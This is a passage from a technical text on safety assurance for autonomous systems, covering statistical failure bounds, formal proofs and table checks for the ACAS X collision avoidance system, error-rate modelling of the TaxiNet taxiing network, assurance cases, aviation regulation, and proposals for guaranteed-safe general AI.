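The reduction is larger if the requirement concerns the probability of failure in the next hour, averaged over the analyst's remaining uncertainty. With $\theta = 0.9$, this probability is at most about $0.039/T$ after $T$ hours without a failure. The bound falls to one in a billion after 39 million hours, which a fleet of 1,000 machines could complete in four and a half years.

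This reasoning suits a shield that should never allow a dangerous action better than it suits a controller that succeeds with probability 0.97 in its own model, because that controller's failure rate cannot be zero. The value of $\theta$ must also allow for the chance that the proof is correct but its model of the world is wrong.

### Combining a model with data

Data about parts of the system can often support a stronger claim than the same number of complete trials. Take a Tiger agent with an unfamiliar microphone. Testers play it 1,000 independent sounds from known sides, and it identifies 850 correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, its accuracy is at least 0.811 with 95 per cent confidence. At that accuracy, a policy that waits for a lead of four opens the safe door with probability 0.997, and higher accuracy only helps. The combined claim is:

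> The set of models contains the true one with 95 per cent confidence, and the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.997 in every model in the set.

The 95 per cent is how often this way of collecting data produces a set that contains the true model, and the 0.997 is how often the policy succeeds if the set contains that model. Scarbro and Mangal's shield, which takes ranges for a camera's error rates from labelled data, relies on the same kind of claim.

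Supporting the same bound with complete trials would take about a thousand games without a failure. The model's advantage grows with the required probability. From the same 1,000 sounds, the team can conclude that a policy that waits for a lead of eight succeeds with probability above 0.99999, which would take about 350,000 games to show directly. The team can also choose its policy after seeing the sounds, because the confidence statement is about the microphone, not any particular policy.

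This advantage depends on the model's structure, which assumes that the microphone is equally accurate on both sides and that errors during a game are independent. The echo described earlier would break the second assumption. A few dozen complete games would probably reveal the echo, so even a short series of trials is a useful check on the model.

Most models have more than one unknown probability, and all the intervals must be correct at once. With 20 unknown probabilities, 99.75 per cent confidence in each interval is enough for 95 per cent confidence in all of them.

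As with false GPS fixes, data alone cannot rule out a rare fall. If testers observe 30,000 steps without a fall, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of one is 0.0001 per step, so the set still includes a model in which the robot is certain to fall down the stairs eventually. To guarantee safety without a time limit, the engineer needs a reason beyond the data to exclude a fall, such as a locked door at the top of the stairs.

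## Case studies in the assurance of autonomous systems

Two aviation projects have applied these methods to systems that are in use or planned for use, and in both, the formal results covered only part of the safety argument. ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, chooses its advice by weighing the states the aircraft might be in, and researchers later proved theorems about when such advice is safe. TaxiNet is a neural network that helps steer a plane along a taxiway, and researchers analysed it with a model built from its measured errors.

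### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The older system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, and Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the design in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

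The designers first treated the problem as an MDP, as if the system knew exactly where both aircraft were. For vertical advice, the state consists of the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The model assumes that the pilot responds after a random delay and that the other aircraft accelerates at random. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large cost. Each advisory has a small cost, and reversing one has an additional cost. A program works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to compute the expected cost $C(q,a)$ of each advisory $a$ in each state $q$ on a grid, and stores the results in a table.

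In flight, the system updates its belief once per second. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, it represents the belief as a finite set of weighted states and chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_q b(q)\, C(q,a)$$

This method, called QMDP, assumes that the agent will know its state from the next step on, so the average cost is optimistic, like the full-observability bound. QMDP also leaves out the benefit of gathering information, but this matters little here because the sensors report every second regardless of the advice.

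Suppose the intruder is either just above or just below, and the table contains these costs:

| Advice | Intruder above | Intruder below |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 1 |
| Descend | 1 | 10 |
| Wait | 3 | 3 |

If the intruder is above with probability 0.7, descending carries an average penalty of 3.7 and waiting carries a penalty of 3, so the system waits. At a probability of 0.9, the average penalty for descending falls to 1.9, so the system tells the pilot to descend.

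Minimising average cost does not guarantee any level of safety, so the designers estimated the level by simulation. In the 2012 results, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision to 4.8 per cent of what it would be without any system, compared with 9.0 per cent for TCAS. (The article gives the improvement in safety as 47 per cent in one place and 54 per cent in another; these figures imply 47 per cent.) ACAS X issued 40 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 2,783 more on approaches to parallel runways.

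Estimates of collision risk depend on a statistical model of how aircraft fly near each other. Katz and colleagues describe models that researchers fitted to nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. They note that if the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, plain simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate it. Testers can simulate dangerous encounters more often and correct for this in the estimate, but the result still depends on the model.

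### What the ACAS X proofs cover

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out where an intruder must be for a given ACAS X advisory to prevent a near mid-air collision with certainty. They did not estimate how often ACAS X fails.

Suppose the system tells a pilot to climb at a speed of at least $u$, and the aircraft's present vertical speed is $v < u$. Measure all heights and speeds relative to the intruder. If the pilot responds immediately with an acceleration of at least $a$, then after $t$ seconds the aircraft has climbed at least

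$$m(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t < (u-v)/a \\[2pt] ut - \dfrac{(u-v)^2}{2a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let the intruder be $r$ feet away horizontally and $h$ feet higher, and let the horizontal distance close at speed $c$. The advisory is safe if, at every time $t \geq 0$,

$$|r - ct| > 500 \quad \text{or} \quad h < m(t) - 100$$

The aircraft then passes above the intruder or has enough horizontal distance from it. The theorem covers every way of complying, including faster climbs, and any sequence of later advisories, as long as each passes the same test. The researchers checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Further theorems allow for a delay before the pilot responds, and for a first advisory that is safe only because a later one can correct it.

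Jeannin and colleagues then checked a development version of the ACAS X table against these conditions. Checking all 648 billion states took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the conditions but another advisory met them.

Of the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, about 15 billion, or nearly 8 per cent, were counterexamples to the basic test. Many were harmless, because ACAS X often puts off a disruptive alert and strengthens its advice later. With the test that allows for a later correction, the number fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. Not all of these lead to collisions, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

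In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher is descending at 25 feet per second, and the horizontal distance between them closes at 200 feet per second. If neither pilot reacts, the aircraft pass after 20 seconds, with the first 560 feet above the intruder. But the ACAS X table advises the first pilot not to climb. If the pilot complies at once, accelerating downward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft levels off 68 feet above its starting height. When they pass, the intruder has descended to 100 feet above that same starting height, leaving only 32 feet of vertical separation unless later advice prevents it. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it.

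In another example, later advice cannot prevent a near collision. The intruder is 1,500 feet away and 300 feet above the pilot's aircraft. It is descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft is descending at 2,000. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. The strongest later advice is to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, which is still slower than the intruder. An immediate instruction to climb would have avoided the near collision.

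The comparison assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly. It also covers only the states stored in the table, although the real system interpolates between them. The theorems assume that the intruder flies straight and that the pilot complies within a set delay. The assumption about the pilot failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one pilot followed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS and two aircraft collided.

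Assuming exact positions leaves out some of the decisions ACAS X makes under uncertainty. In the cost table above, the best advice is to descend if the intruder is above and to climb if it is below, but at a probability of 0.7 the system waits. Checking only the best advice in each state would miss the decision to wait. The theorems could still cover it, because an advisory that passes the test for every possible intruder position is safe for the true one. A shield could enforce this test across all possible positions during flight, although it might cause more alerts.

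Later work relaxed some of the assumptions and reduced the proof effort. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), whose method automatically derives an explicit safe region from the trajectory. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the safety theorem from one formulation of the safe region to another without reproving it from scratch.

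Flight tests covered parts of the system that the proofs did not. Katz and colleagues report 279 scripted encounters during the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, followed by nine months of flights across the United States. The later flights led to changes in the tracking software, which supplies the positions that the 2016 comparison assumed to be exact.

### TaxiNet: a network replaced by its error rates

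Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a camera and a neural network, TaxiNet, to estimate a plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then steers the plane. The network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, so analysing every possible image directly is impractical. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates.

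They divided the plane's position into five bands and its heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. The table shows how often the network output each heading band.

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

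The paper states that the network does not mistake left for right. This is nearly true for position: the network made that mistake on 8 of the 7,024 images taken when the plane was off centre. But when the plane was heading right, the network reported left more than a tenth of the time.

The rest of the analysis is like checking a finite-state controller. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the error table, the controller chooses a steering action based on that estimate, and a simple model of the plane determines its next position and heading. These steps form a Markov chain. The model checker PRISM computed the probability that the plane either leaves the taxiway, by moving more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turns more than 35 degrees. One such calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

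Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of consecutive failures. About 82 per cent of the images passed. Among these, the network's accuracy rose from 70 to 76 per cent for heading and from 62 to 66 per cent for position. The check also lowered the computed probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far.

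The model treats repeated images as independent. If 17.9 per cent of images fail, three in a row fail with probability $0.179^3$, or about 0.006. But if fog caused the first failure, the next two images will probably fail too, and the system will stop far more often than the model predicts.

To allow for the limited number of images, the researchers computed confidence intervals for the two failure probabilities at levels from 95 to 99 per cent. These calculations were much slower and covered at most four steps in two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data. The network never reported right when the plane was heading left, but after 2,101 images the 95 per cent upper bound on that error is still 0.0014. At that rate, the error would have about a 4 per cent chance of occurring at least once over 30 steps with the plane heading left.

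The analysis relies most heavily on the assumption that the chance of an error depends only on the modelled position and heading. Suppose the plane is slightly right of centre, where the network reports "centre" with probability 0.339. If errors are independent, it does so five times in a row with probability 0.0045. But if a shadow on the taxiway causes the error and stays in view, the probability can be as high as 0.339. The Tiger agent's echo caused the same problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume independent images from a fixed distribution, and leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

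The assumption can fail badly when lighting changes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measured TaxiNet's errors separately in bright and dark conditions. With the plane centred and heading straight, the network was correct on 964 bright images and output one particular wrong heading on 44. In the dark, it was correct on 499 images and output the same wrong heading on 621.

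The 2025 paper therefore analyses each condition separately. It looks for a set of probability distributions over the plane's states with two properties. From any distribution in the set, the chance of failure at the next step is at most $\varepsilon$ in every condition. If no failure occurs, the new distribution is also in the set. The probability of failure over $n$ steps is then at most $n\varepsilon$, even if the lighting changes along the way. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, for example, the bound for 30 steps is 0.03. The bound still depends on having an accurate error table for each condition.

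A more recent alternative keeps the neural network in the analysis and models the images it receives. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) learns a stochastic model of camera images for taxiing and emergency braking, and compares it with images held out from training. The paper runs its verification procedure only on the braking task.

### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

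An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. It starts with a main claim, such as "the plane will stay on the taxiway", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then see which evidence supports which claim, and where the argument relies on an assumption.

A verified policy supports one of these smaller claims, that the installed policy meets its specification in the model with at least a stated probability. A certified lower bound on the value can justify a design decision, such as the choice of a sensor, but it supports this claim only if engineers install the policy from which the bound was derived. The remaining claims need other evidence.

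| Claim | Evidence for ACAS X | Evidence for TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
| The policy meets the specification in the model | Safe-region theorems and a check of the table, which found counterexamples | Markov chain analysis of up to 30 steps |
| The model matches the world | Radar data and flight tests | 11,108 labelled images |
| The specification describes what safety requires | The internationally used definition of a near mid-air collision | Limits based on the taxiway's dimensions |
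| The software carries out the policy | Published table and code, and approval of each manufacturer's equipment | Outside the study |
| The system operates under the assumed conditions | Pilot procedures and monitoring in service | Assumed |

The ACAS X specification uses near mid-air collisions as a proxy for what people care about. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, so the definition is cautious. But avoiding another aircraft is not enough if the advice sends the plane into the ground, so ACAS X also applies penalties during flight that discourage descending at low altitude. These penalties can change the chosen advisory, so checking the stored table does not verify the final decision.

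Researchers have compressed ACAS X tables into neural networks, which take up less memory but may give different advice in some states. A proof about the tables therefore does not automatically apply to the networks, or vice versa. The same is true of a neural network and a controller extracted from it.

Much of the evidence about operating conditions concerns people. The ACAS X theorems assume that pilots comply, and current procedures support this assumption by giving collision advisories priority over instructions from air traffic control. In service, the aircraft broadcasts each advisory that tells the pilot to manoeuvre, so regulators and operators can look for problems that the tests missed.

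The weakest claim in an assurance argument can limit the whole argument. Suppose a policy fails with probability at most 0.001 if the model is right, and an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is seriously wrong. Without evidence about how the policy behaves in that case, the analyst can show only that the probability of failure is at most about 0.051. Improving the verified figure to 0.0001 lowers this bound only to about 0.0501, while better evidence about the model could lower it much more.

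### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in stages. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In it, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and assess the safety risks of errors. Its proposed successor, Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

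EASA has also begun to turn this guidance into regulation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a general framework that follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA plans a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard being developed for certifying machine learning in aircraft, is narrower. According to The Air Current, its first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. That could include a fixed network like TaxiNet but would exclude a policy learned by trial and error. In August 2025, the standard's developers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE also lists a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement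 learning, with a target date of June 2027.

ACAS X avoided much of this difficulty because its policy is a fixed table that regulators can standardise. FlightGlobal reports that European law has allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to the older system, TCAS, since 10 March 2025. An undated FAA presentation lists no approvals granted or applied for under the first US equipment standard, but the International Federation of Airworthiness says the system is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft.

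### Guarantees for general AI agents

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such guarantees to much more general AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model that describes how the system affects its environment, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee may be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The TaxiNet study has the same three components, but the probabilities it computes depend on estimated error rates, so they are not sound bounds for the real plane.

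If the world model is a finite POMDP and a violation means reaching a hazard, the earlier results on safety and on checking single controllers apply, so undecidability is not necessarily the main obstacle. Checking a large neural network with a long memory may take far too much computation, but the theorems do not rule it out.

A more basic objection is that no adequate world model exists. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbolic models, and that the dangers people most want to rule out are too complex to model accurately enough. For example, an AI agent that sends messages affects the world through the people who read them, so a proof that it causes no harm would need a reliable limit on how those readers might respond. The specification would also have to define harm in terms of the model's variables, which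 is much harder than defining a near mid-air collision as a distance in feet.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies in part that the model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and the intended use, and where feasible it should allow for more outcomes than can happen. Jeannin and colleagues modeled pilots this way, allowing every response that complied with the advisory instead of predicting how a pilot would fly.

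With more cautious assumptions about the pilot, which allowed longer delays and stronger accelerations before the pilot complied, the number of states in which no advisory passed the basic test rose from 10.4 billion to 13.5 billion. For an agent that sends messages, a model that allowed every possible human response might leave no message that passes.

Another reply is to restrict what the AI system does. A verified component could limit an AI that controls one well-understood process, such as part of a power grid, much as a shield limits a learning agent. Engineers could then test their model of the process against the process itself, but the guarantee would not cover the same AI in other uses. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on this approach in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme.

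The image models from September 2026 make progress on one small part of the problem by letting a verifier analyse a neural network together with the range of images it might receive. They describe what a single camera sees during one driving or taxiing task, and do not model how people respond to an agent's actions.
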